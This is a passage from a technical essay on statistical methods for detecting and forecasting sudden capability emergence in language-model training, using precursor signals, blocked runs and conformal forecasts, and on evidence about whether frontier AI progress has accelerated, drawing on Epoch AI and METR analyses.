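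Using different questions for each signal removes one source of dependence, but another remains because all three signals are measured on the same checkpoint. Simulating all three series together would correct the false alarm rate, but the method would still test only whether anything changed.

Fisher's method also has a version for the two-of-three rule, which uses only the two largest p-values, but it too needs independence. Simes' method is safer under some forms of positive dependence. For two of three signals, it gives the largest p-value or twice the middle one, whichever is smaller.

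Fisher's method is more useful for combining the same signal from separately trained runs. If three seeds give p-values of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, the combined p-value is 0.025, which is reasonable evidence that the signal changed in at least one run.

### How close in time the breaks must be

Three significant breaks may be unrelated if they occur far apart in training. The tester should therefore set an agreement window, the greatest distance at which breaks still count as one event. The window only removes alarms, so the conjunction rule's p-value remains valid. The tester has to set the window before seeing where the breaks fall, because otherwise they could always choose one wide enough to include all three.

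The search for precursors should extend backwards from the change in behaviour, and it should cover more steps when the model learns more slowly. In Howe's first set of language-model runs, the ability appeared a median of 975 steps after the internal signal. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size (the number of examples per training step) made it 2.35 times as long. A fixed window of about 1,000 steps would have been too short to link the signal to the ability in the runs with halved settings.

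The gap varied much less as a share of the training time. Across 80 runs, the warning signal appeared a median of 84% of the way to the ability, and always between 74% and 90%. Howe then predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the signal appeared, and all five new runs at an untried learning rate fell within that range. If the signal appears at step 10,000, the developer would expect the ability between steps 11,100 and 13,600.

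These figures come from one ability in small transformers, so a developer should measure the ratio again for each capability. Some internal changes come so early that a window wide enough to connect them to the capability would connect almost any two events in the run. In Billa's largest Pythia model, for example, RankMe reached its minimum thousands of steps before the model could do any logical deduction.

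Wide windows also make coincidences likely. If each of three series has one break at a random, independent position, all three will fall within a tenth of the run about 3% of the time, within a fifth of it 10% of the time, and within half of it 50% of the time. The risk is higher early in training, when many measurements change quickly. A new learning rate or data mixture can also shift every signal at once, so the developer should record such changes and compare them with the breaks.

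The estimated positions are uncertain too, and different methods can disagree widely about them, as they did in Manna and colleagues' study of grammar learning. The tester should use the same method for every signal and put an interval around each position, since a difference between positions that is smaller than those intervals means little. The gap between checkpoints also limits how precisely the tester can date a break.

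During a live run, the window also determines when a precursor alarm expires. Under Howe's ratio, a developer who sees the internal signal at step 10,000 could test more often until step 13,600, then withdraw the alarm if the scores have not changed.

### Several measures of the same text

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, inferred a phase transition from several continuous measures that changed at about the same time. They trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on a collection of Shakespeare's writing, using five seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and classified each word in the output as correct if it appeared in the training text and incorrect otherwise.

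Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The researchers also counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and calculated the index of dispersion for each count, which is the variance divided by the mean. This index is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. The index fell from near 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to near 1 for incorrect words.

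These measures all come from the same generated text, and the two dispersion indices are mathematically linked. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the counts of correct and incorrect words add up to 21 and have the same variance. Hong and Hong nevertheless call the measures independent and argue that their agreement rules out an artefact of the metric.

A simple model reproduces the reversal in dispersion. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a 21-word window then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the index of dispersion (variance divided by mean) is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 10% to 90%, the index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The index is below 1 even though the words are independent, so a value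 below 1 is not by itself evidence of the hidden order that Hong and Hong infer from it. The right baseline for counts in a fixed window is the binomial distribution, not the Poisson.

Their other main statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson. It uses the same counts, so a rising share of correct words changes it as well. The simple model does not explain why the index for correct words also moved briefly back towards 1 during the transition. A temporary fall in the share of correct words or some real clustering could have caused that.

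The measures are also less smooth than they seem. By default, Hong and Hong used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely next character. A slight shift in probability can then change the text abruptly if a different character becomes the most likely. The measures vary continuously with the text, so they can jump when it does. The log-probability of correct words in unseen text would have been a better check on the scoring.

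Hong and Hong report no significance test or comparison with a smooth null curve, and they did not fix an agreement window. They date the transition to epochs 230 to 250, but describe step 300 as "approaching transition" and say that the output at step 350 coincides with the transition. They did not measure activations or attention, and they acknowledge that the link to internal changes remains open.

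The researchers report the same pattern in all five seeds, which is good evidence that these models began to produce longer, recognisable words during this part of training. For a detector, however, the measures are all one kind of behavioural evidence. They do not establish that the change was faster than a smooth curve would allow or that the network reorganised internally.

### The complete procedure on an invented example

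All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer follows 40 capabilities through a training run of 40,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. One of these capabilities is code tracing, in which the model reads five lines of code and states the final value of a variable.

1. Register the plan. The developer will call code tracing usable if the lower end of the 95% interval for exact match is above 80%. The smallest jump worth reporting is 10 percentage points. The breaks in the two scores must be within 10% of each other, and the internal break must come at 70% to 100% of the step at which the smooth score breaks. Runs of a smaller model provided these timing limits.

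2. Prepare the tests. The developer writes 500 questions for the scan and another 500, in different formats, for confirmation. An earlier run serves to choose the prompts, null curves and steepness limits, which the developer then freezes.

3. Measure three signals at every checkpoint. The thresholded score is exact match, and the smooth score is the log-probability of the correct answer. For the internal measurement, a linear probe predicts the variable's final value from the activations, and the developer records its selectivity.

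4. Test each signal for a break. After the run, the developer compares each series with its smooth null curve, using a bootstrap with 9,999 artificial series that covers the search over positions. The p-values are 0.0012 for exact match, 0.0003 for log-probability and 0.0180 for the probe.

5. Scan the 40 capabilities for a change in at least one signal. For code tracing, the combined p-value is 3 × 0.0003 = 0.0009. The four smallest combined values among the 40 are 0.0003, 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.0045. Their Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.0050, so all four capabilities become candidates. None of the other 36 meets its threshold.

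6. Retest the candidates on new data. The developer trains a second model with a different seed and tests it on the confirmation questions, without changing the analysis. A developer who cannot afford a second run could put the new questions to the saved checkpoints, but the conclusion would then cover only the original run, and the two stages would share its noise. The results for code tracing are:

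| Signal | Break in first run | p-value | Break in second run | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Step 25,000 | 0.0012 | Step 27,000 | 0.0020 |
| Log-probability | Step 24,000 | 0.0003 | Step 26,000 | 0.0004 |
| Probe selectivity | Step 20,000 | 0.0180 | Step 21,000 | 0.0110 |

7. Apply the conjunction rule to the second run. The largest p-value for code tracing is 0.0110. For the other three candidates, it is 0.0310, 0.2400 and 0.6100. Holm's first threshold for four candidates is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so code tracing passes. The next threshold is 0.05/3 = 0.0167, which 0.0310 exceeds, so the other candidates fail.

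8. Check the timing. In the second run, exact match broke at 27,000/26,000 = 1.04 times the step of the log-probability break, within the 10% limit. The probe broke at 21,000/26,000 = 81% of that step, also within its limits.

9. Check the scoring rule and the size of the jump. At step 30,000 of the second run, the earlier trend in log-probability implies an exact match of 14%, but the model scores 46%. Converting the log-probabilities measured at that checkpoint gives 45%. The model's probabilities therefore left their trend, and the scoring rule does not explain the jump. The estimated jump in exact match is 30 points, with a 95% interval of 14 to 46, so the whole interval is above the 10-point minimum.

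10. Report each finding, then the verdict:

| Question | Finding | Evidence from the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Is code tracing usable? | No | Exact match is 58% at the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval of 54% to 62%; the plan requires the lower end to exceed 80% |
| Did progress break from its trend? | Yes | Both scores broke within 1,000 steps of each other, and the jump exceeds the registered minimum |
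| Did the model change internally? | Yes | Probe selectivity broke 5,000 steps before the log-probability; nobody has tested whether the model uses this information |
| Overall verdict | Regime shift, not yet usable | All three signals passed the conjunction rule, after correction for four candidates, and met the timing limits |

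## How are false alarms and missed events measured?

A developer measures a detector's false alarm rate on training runs where the capability never appears, and its misses and warning time on runs where it does. The calculated error rates in the code-tracing example hold only if the null curve and the noise model are right. Runs with a known outcome test the whole detector, including choices that no formula covers, such as which internal signal to watch.

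No public collection of models provides runs in which the capability could not form, so Howe built 33 of them. The resulting forecasts were accurate, but only for one simple ability in very small networks.

### Runs in which the capability cannot appear

A warning signal looks more reliable than it is if researchers study only the cases where the event happened. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated systems that changed state purely by chance. Among the systems that changed, common warning statistics gave false positives more often than normal. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show warning signals but never have a sudden transition.

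Ordinary training rarely produces runs in which the capability never forms. In *PolyPythias*, only two of the 50 runs were outliers in final accuracy for their size. A run without the capability may also have stopped before it had time to form, as some of Yang's grokking runs probably did. An alarm in such a run may be correct, so it shouldn't count as false. The developer therefore needs blocked runs, which are built so that the capability cannot form.

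One way to block an ability is to remove its training signal. Howe tested for induction, the ability to continue repeated sequences, and ten of the blocked runs used an artificial language identical to the normal one except that nothing in it repeated. Real text always contains repetition, but a developer can stop the model from learning from it. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters and excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair.

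At step 5,000, the altered model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normal one. A control model with the same number of tokens left out at random scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not explain the difference. But the block was incomplete. By the end of training, the altered model's accuracy was 66% below normal and one attention head had developed a strong induction pattern, so an alarm in a run like this could be partly right.

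Making a milder change to the training text gives a detector a harder test. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurred in their training text and how reliably the same token followed it. When recurrences made up 10% of positions, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. A run just below this boundary closely resembles a normal one, so a detector has to respond to the ability rather than to some other difference between the runs.

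Another way is to use an architecture that usually can't learn the capability. Small transformers normally need two layers for induction, so Howe trained five one-layer transformers. These runs are easy to make, but one-layer networks differ from two-layer ones in many other ways, any of which could prevent an alarm.

The most demanding test is a trap in which the capability cannot form, but its precursor should form anyway because it is useful for something else. Previous-token heads, a precursor of induction, may already have another use in real text. Şahin and colleagues note that these heads can also help a model combine tokens into words.

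### Delay, lead time and misses

All these measurements depend on when the event happened. Howe dated induction to the point where the model's advantage at predicting repeated tokens reached 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. An earlier definition used half of each run's own maximum as the threshold, but it failed when one Pythia run had an outlier late in training. The developer should keep measuring after the event, because abilities can fade. For example, Pythia-70M's induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

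Detection delay is the time from the event to the alarm, and lead time is the time from the alarm to the event. In the change-detection methods that Halme and Koivunen review, any alarm before the change is false. A forecaster aims to warn before the event, and its alarm is false only if the event never happens. Before scoring a detector, a developer has to decide whether it should detect events that have already happened or forecast them.

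For a detector that reacts to changes, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

delay ≈ log γ / I,

where γ is the average number of checkpoints before a false alarm and I measures how different the scores are before and after the change. If normally distributed scores rise by μ standard errors, I is μ²/2. With one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints, detecting a rise of one standard error takes about 14 checkpoints, and a rise of two takes three or four. Halving the standard error therefore cuts the delay to a quarter. Accepting ten times as many false alarms cuts it by only a third.

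Lead time means little without a limit on false alarms, because a detector that always goes off at the first step has the longest lead. Howe therefore chose thresholds on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the negative runs, and measured the lead on other runs. An alarm after the event scored zero, and no alarm counted as a miss.

After a fit with a single negative run gave a useless threshold, Howe required at least five negative runs in each set. With just five, the measured false alarm rate can only be a multiple of 20%, so a 5% limit allows no false alarms. Even if none occur, the true rate could be as high as 45% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

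A capability can also emerge without its supposed precursor, which leads to a miss. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads drive much of in-context learning. In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, the altered model never went through the usual jump in induction, but it still learned to infer tasks from examples in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same time as the normal model. Across 34 such tasks, it scored 19.5% on average, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers removed examples that contained the test answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. A detector that waited for the jump in induction would have missed these abilities. Developers should therefore test a precursor both by blocking the capability and by suppressing the precursor.

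### Forecasts with a stated coverage

A forecast is more useful if it gives a range of steps, and its coverage is the share of runs in which the event falls inside the range. Split-conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors:

1. Choose a forecasting rule using one group of runs, for example "the ability appears 975 steps after the alarm".
2. Apply the rule to n other runs, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
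3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For coverage of 1 − α, take the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new run, forecast the rule's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 15 calibration runs and a 90% target, the position is 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, rounded up to 15, so the forecast uses the largest of the 15 errors.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that average coverage is at least the target no matter how poor the rule is, although a poor rule makes the ranges wide. The proof requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling the runs would not change their joint probabilities. New runs of the same recipe with different seeds meet this requirement, but a run of a new recipe generally does not.

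The guarantee also holds only on average across many calibration sets. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, warn that the coverage from one small set often falls below the target. With 15 runs, the true coverage is below 90% about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵) and below 82% about 5% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes about 1,000 calibration points as sufficient for most purposes, which is far more training runs than most developers can afford.

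### Thirty seeds of one small transformer

Howe trained a two-layer transformer on the artificial language with 30 seeds. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm preceded it in every run. The rank correlation between alarm time and induction time was 0.977, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.995. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to induction.

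Training loss ranked the seeds equally well, also with a correlation of 0.977, using a threshold that Howe chose with hindsight to give the best result. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it crossed the threshold 25 steps after the ability appeared, so the loss was registering the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, but concluded that this was a mistake because correlation ignores how early the warning comes. The slight improvement in the model's behaviour before the jump did not predict the jump's timing (a correlation of −0.03).

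Howe used 15 seeds for conformal calibration, which gave a forecast of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Induction emerged within that range in all 15 of the other seeds. This accuracy is less impressive given that all 30 events happened within 1,750 steps of one another, so a constant forecast of step 6,525 would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. The precursor still improved on this by narrowing the range from 1,750 steps to 300.

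None of the 15 blocked runs raised an alarm. In the ten without repetition, the score of the previous-token head never exceeded 0.061. Howe had expected the head to form anyway and cause false alarms, but it did not, because each new token in this language depended only on the current one, and looking further back was useless unless something repeated. Removing repetition removed both the precursor and the capability, so these runs were an easy test for false alarms.

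### When the precursor has another use

Howe then built a trap language in which the next token also depended on the previous one. Previous-token heads now helped with prediction whether or not the text contained repetition. As a result, the previous-token head crossed its threshold between steps 650 and 4,400 in every blocked run, producing the ten false alarms described earlier.

The behavioural signal, an early improvement at predicting repeated tokens, was also unreliable alone, giving brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Howe had preregistered a rule that required both signals at the same evaluation. The rule removed the false alarms, and in ten normal runs it ranked the seeds perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

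This is strong evidence against relying on one circuit, but weaker evidence for the combined rule in general, because Howe designed the trap to produce a false internal signal. A language that also produced a lasting behavioural signal without induction might cause a false alarm under the combined rule. Good traps are also hard to build. Howe's first attempt was a language the network could not learn, so training did not favour forming the head. The second was so rich that induction did not appear before training ended.

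### Three trials with frozen rules

Howe then fixed each forecasting rule before training new models and scored it once. The first row of the table shows the original test for comparison.

| What changed | Forecast for the ability | Events in range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | The same | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
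| New artificial language | The same | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

The forecast in steps worked in the first two trials because those changes hardly affected how long induction took to appear. Changing the learning rate does affect it, so the last trial used the ratio.

After an alarm at step 5,500, the ratio predicts induction between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a range of 1,375 steps instead of 300. In the original 30 seeds, that would have been little better than the constant forecast. The ratio is useful when the developer changes the recipe and a constant forecast no longer applies.

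The trials are also small. The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for true coverage is 74% for a result of ten out of ten, 61% for nine out of ten, and 55% for five out of five. Howe kept dated plans in a public code repository but did not register them with an outside body.

### Forecasters that failed on new runs

Howe had developed the method on 466 grokking runs, in which small networks learned modular arithmetic or classified handwritten digits. Many of the forecasters failed. Thresholds fitted on either domain did not work on the other. In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms at or below 5%. Some networks that never generalised had formed the right internal structure and showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising.

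Another forecaster used the spectrum of the activations and needed no labelled answers. It had a lead of 34,200 steps in the first validation but gave false alarms on new runs. A closer look showed that it mostly detected Howe's changes to the training procedure rather than the approach of generalisation. A developer can catch this kind of error by applying the same change to both blocked and normal runs.

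One forecaster still worked for digit classification after Howe changed the training recipe. It combined a probe of the network's representations with a permitted range for the overall size of the parameters. Howe took this range from earlier studies instead of fitting it to the new data. The forecaster had a median lead of 12,400 steps and no misses. This suggests that knowledge of the mechanism carries over to a new recipe better than fitted thresholds do.

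### What zero false alarms in 33 runs can exclude

The combined rule gave no false alarms in the 33 blocked runs. If the true false alarm rate is f and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − f)³³. This probability falls to 5% when f is 8.7%, so the data exclude higher rates with 95% confidence. A developer who followed 40 capabilities using a detector with an 8.7% false alarm rate could still expect three or four false alarms. Excluding rates above 5% would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm, and excluding rates above 1% would take 299.

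This calculation assumes that the 33 runs are a random sample of one kind of case, which they are not. Only the ten trap runs seriously tested the rule, and zero false alarms in ten runs rules out only rates above 26%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of runs. The original rule gave false alarms in all ten trap runs and none of the other 23, for an overall rate of 30%. If Howe had trained twice as many trap runs, that rate would have been 47%. A developer should therefore report the false alarm rate separately for each kind of blocked run.

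### Forecasts from the training settings

Aoyama and colleagues forecast induction before training begins. They fitted the number of training steps U at which induction heads start to form as

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Model size made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

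The formula gives far more notice than any precursor, but it predicts the same step for every seed. It also omits the learning rate, which Howe found affects when the event happens. A high correlation can also hide substantial errors because the settings covered a wide range. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads form at about step 390. Howe measured an induction score of only 0.019 at step 512 and 0.93 at step 1,000, so the heads formed at least 30% later than predicted.

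The methods work well together because a developer could use the formula to decide when to save checkpoints more often, and then use the precursor to refine the forecast for that run.

### What a developer with one large run could copy

A developer usually trains a frontier model once. That run has at most one event per capability and no blocked version for comparison, so the developer cannot use it to calculate a false alarm rate or coverage. Both have to be measured on smaller models.

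Public checkpoints can supply some of the normal runs. *PolyPythias* has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when induction appears, so all its seeds seem to gain induction at the same time. It is more useful for abilities that appear later and at more varied times, such as the repetition task that Baherwani and colleagues studied. It contains no blocked runs.

The developer would have to train those runs, but they need not be long. Şahin and colleagues' control run lasted 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, which was enough to show that leaving out random tokens does not prevent copying. Howe recommends training normal runs, blocked runs and traps, measuring the ratio between the alarm and the event for the capability, and freezing the rule before the main run. The developer should repeat the calibration after any change to the recipe that could alter how long the capability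 takes to appear. Checking that the ratio stays the same across several model sizes would also help, because one large model is not exchangeable with a set of small ones, so the conformal guarantee does not extend to it.

The choice of precursor is the hardest part to copy, because researchers know of no suitable circuit for most dangerous skills. Removing the training signal is also harder for a skill such as software exploitation, which may draw on ordinary programming knowledge throughout the training data. Without a tested precursor, a developer can measure how quickly a detector reacts after a capability appears, but cannot promise a warning beforehand.

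## Can the same tests show that frontier AI progress has changed pace?

The tests show that the best available models improved faster on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reasoning after early 2024 than before, but the data barely distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The evidence for a further acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 is weaker, because it rests on few scores and Anthropic has kept most of the supporting detail secret.

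These tests are hardest to apply to release dates. Only about 17 frontier models have set records in four years. Successive models from one developer share code, data and sometimes the same pre-trained network, so their scores don't vary independently. Outsiders can't apply the three-signal conjunction rule to closed models because they can't see the models' internals. Researchers also can't repeat the industry's history to check a result, as they can repeat a training run with another seed.

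### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because early models fail the hard tests and recent models get nearly perfect scores on the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links the tests through models that took several of them. If an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, the two models can be compared through a third that took both tests.

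The method uses the formula from item response theory but treats each benchmark as one item. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The choice of benchmarks affects the trend. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding questions. A single capability number also hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images.

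A more basic objection is that one point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that claims about the pace of progress need a scale with equal units, and that AI has none. The objection is stronger against a gradual acceleration than against a sharp break. Suppose we plot f(C) instead of capability C, where f is a smooth, rising function. The slope becomes f′(C) × dC/dt. Capability is the same just before and just after a sharp bend, so f′(C) cancels and the ratio of the two slopes doesn't change. But rescaling can create a gradual acceleration, since a straight line in C becomes an accelerating curve in exp(C). In practice, records are months apart, so nobody can measure the slope just before and just after a break.

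### How often the detector is wrong

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could be used to detect an acceleration. They simulated benchmark scores for models whose capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast. They then estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with one bend at the best-fitting date, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a threshold.

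With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models accelerated. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

On average, the detector gave false alarms in 38% of simulations without an acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the detector caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate is probably high because the rule uses the ratio of the slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. A few high scores at the end of a series can produce a large ratio. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

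On real data, the detector estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. This is just below the detector's threshold of 2, so it would not count as a detected acceleration.

### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record. The best-fitting break in the trend was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, or 1.85 times the earlier pace. Epoch describes this as a 90% acceleration.

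Epoch chose the date of the change by trying 5,000 candidates, so the ordinary p-value is too low. Its published measures of fit imply an F-statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. The p-value would be about 0.7% if the date had been fixed in advance, but allowing for the search raises it to roughly 4%, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. The correction is modest because neighboring candidates were only hours apart and gave nearly identical fits.

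That p-value comes from comparing the broken line with a single straight line. Epoch didn't compare the broken line with smooth exponential growth, but the published scores allow that comparison. For the 17 records, the BIC is 50.4 for the straight line, about 48.1 for the best exponential curve and 47.0 for the broken line, where lower is better. The broken line's lead of about one point over the exponential curve is too small to distinguish a sudden break from a smooth acceleration.

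The size and date of the change are uncertain too. When Epoch resampled the models, the 90% interval for the slope ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

The starting point also matters, because the first model in the data set automatically counts as a record. The record rose by 14.6 points in the first 14 weeks, from DeepMind's Gopher to GPT-3.5, and then by 8.6 points over the next 25 months, to GPT-4 Turbo. Starting at GPT-3.5 would make the earlier trend slower and the break larger. Epoch says that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

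### Eight curves on four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a better test, which judged eight curves by how well each predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. The curves were a straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that accelerate smoothly. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, added one observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, they chose the error over the next six months as the main measure.

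Epoch applied the test to the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (explained below), an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. The first three showed an acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and growth two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. Several smooth curves also predicted the data well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

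WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a straight line predicted them best. The benchmark has little early data. It also allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, while recent training has concentrated on other settings.

The test penalises curves that fit noise in past data, and its conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data. But the researchers knew about reasoning models when they chose the curves, so the division between the two kinds was not a blind prediction.

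Epoch ranked the curves by removing observations one at a time, or in blocks for daily data, and checking whether the best curve changed. This can show whether the result depends on a single model. It doesn't measure how often the same ranking would appear if progress had followed a straight line, and Epoch says the method is not a formal statistical test. A bootstrap that simulated steady progress and repeated the whole comparison would estimate this false alarm rate.

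The three positive results are also less independent than they seem. The capabilities index and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a set of mock competition problems. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Agreement among the three is good evidence of faster progress in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers, but not of faster progress in general.

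### Equal steps in METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time that skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If people need t minutes for a task, METR's original method models the chance of success as

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t.

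The log-odds are zero at a 50% chance, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR estimates α and β for each model.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They used a flexible curve instead of log₂ t to convert the time t a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

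This unevenness can make progress appear to change pace when it hasn't. Suppose a model family gains one unit of ability every six months. Suppose also that doubling a task's length normally adds one unit of difficulty, but adds only 0.2 units between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon would rise from 2 to 30 minutes in about five months, while the same 15-fold rise elsewhere on the scale would take nearly two years.

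The frontier was in this flat range shortly before and during the supposed break, so steady gains in ability could have looked like an acceleration. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 30 minutes in October 2024. Steady gains can't easily explain all of the apparent acceleration, since horizons kept growing quickly beyond the flat range, to about 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. But the flat range may have made the break seem to come earlier than it did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the long-run exponential growth.

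Estimates of the break in METR's series differ. Epoch found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, a 75% acceleration. One set of estimates in the discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* put the median date of the break in late April 2024, with a 90% range from the start of 2023 to May 2024. That whole range is before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

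The average growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR timed only a few people on each task and used expert estimates where it lacked valid times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in these human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that grows with task length does. METR may have introduced the second kind of error by using more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

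The tasks have changed as well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two versions of the measurements, the second with more tasks. A tester should use one version for the whole series, because switching versions at the suspected break could create a false one. In the title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

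### Anthropic since October 2025

Secondary accounts of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview give slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. A range that wide would mean the result depends heavily on how the analyst draws the two lines. The later Opus 4.7 reportedly fell near the old trend, so the one high score before it is weak evidence of a lasting change in slope.

METR examined the question with access to unreleased models and other internal data. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

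The interval excludes steady progress under the main method, but the low end of the range across methods shows hardly any acceleration. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that a true ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It also warned that the scores may not reflect broader, less clearly defined work, and that overfitting to benchmarks or Anthropic's slow earlier growth may have inflated the estimate. The review began in August 2026, ten months after the supposed break, so most of the later scores were not a fresh test of that date.

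The same data may also fit a jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that the public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. It says that recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's data and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

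The unreleased models add less information than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay infers that each pair comes from the same pre-trained model. If so, the errors within each pair are probably correlated, and a test that treats them as independent will give too narrow an interval.

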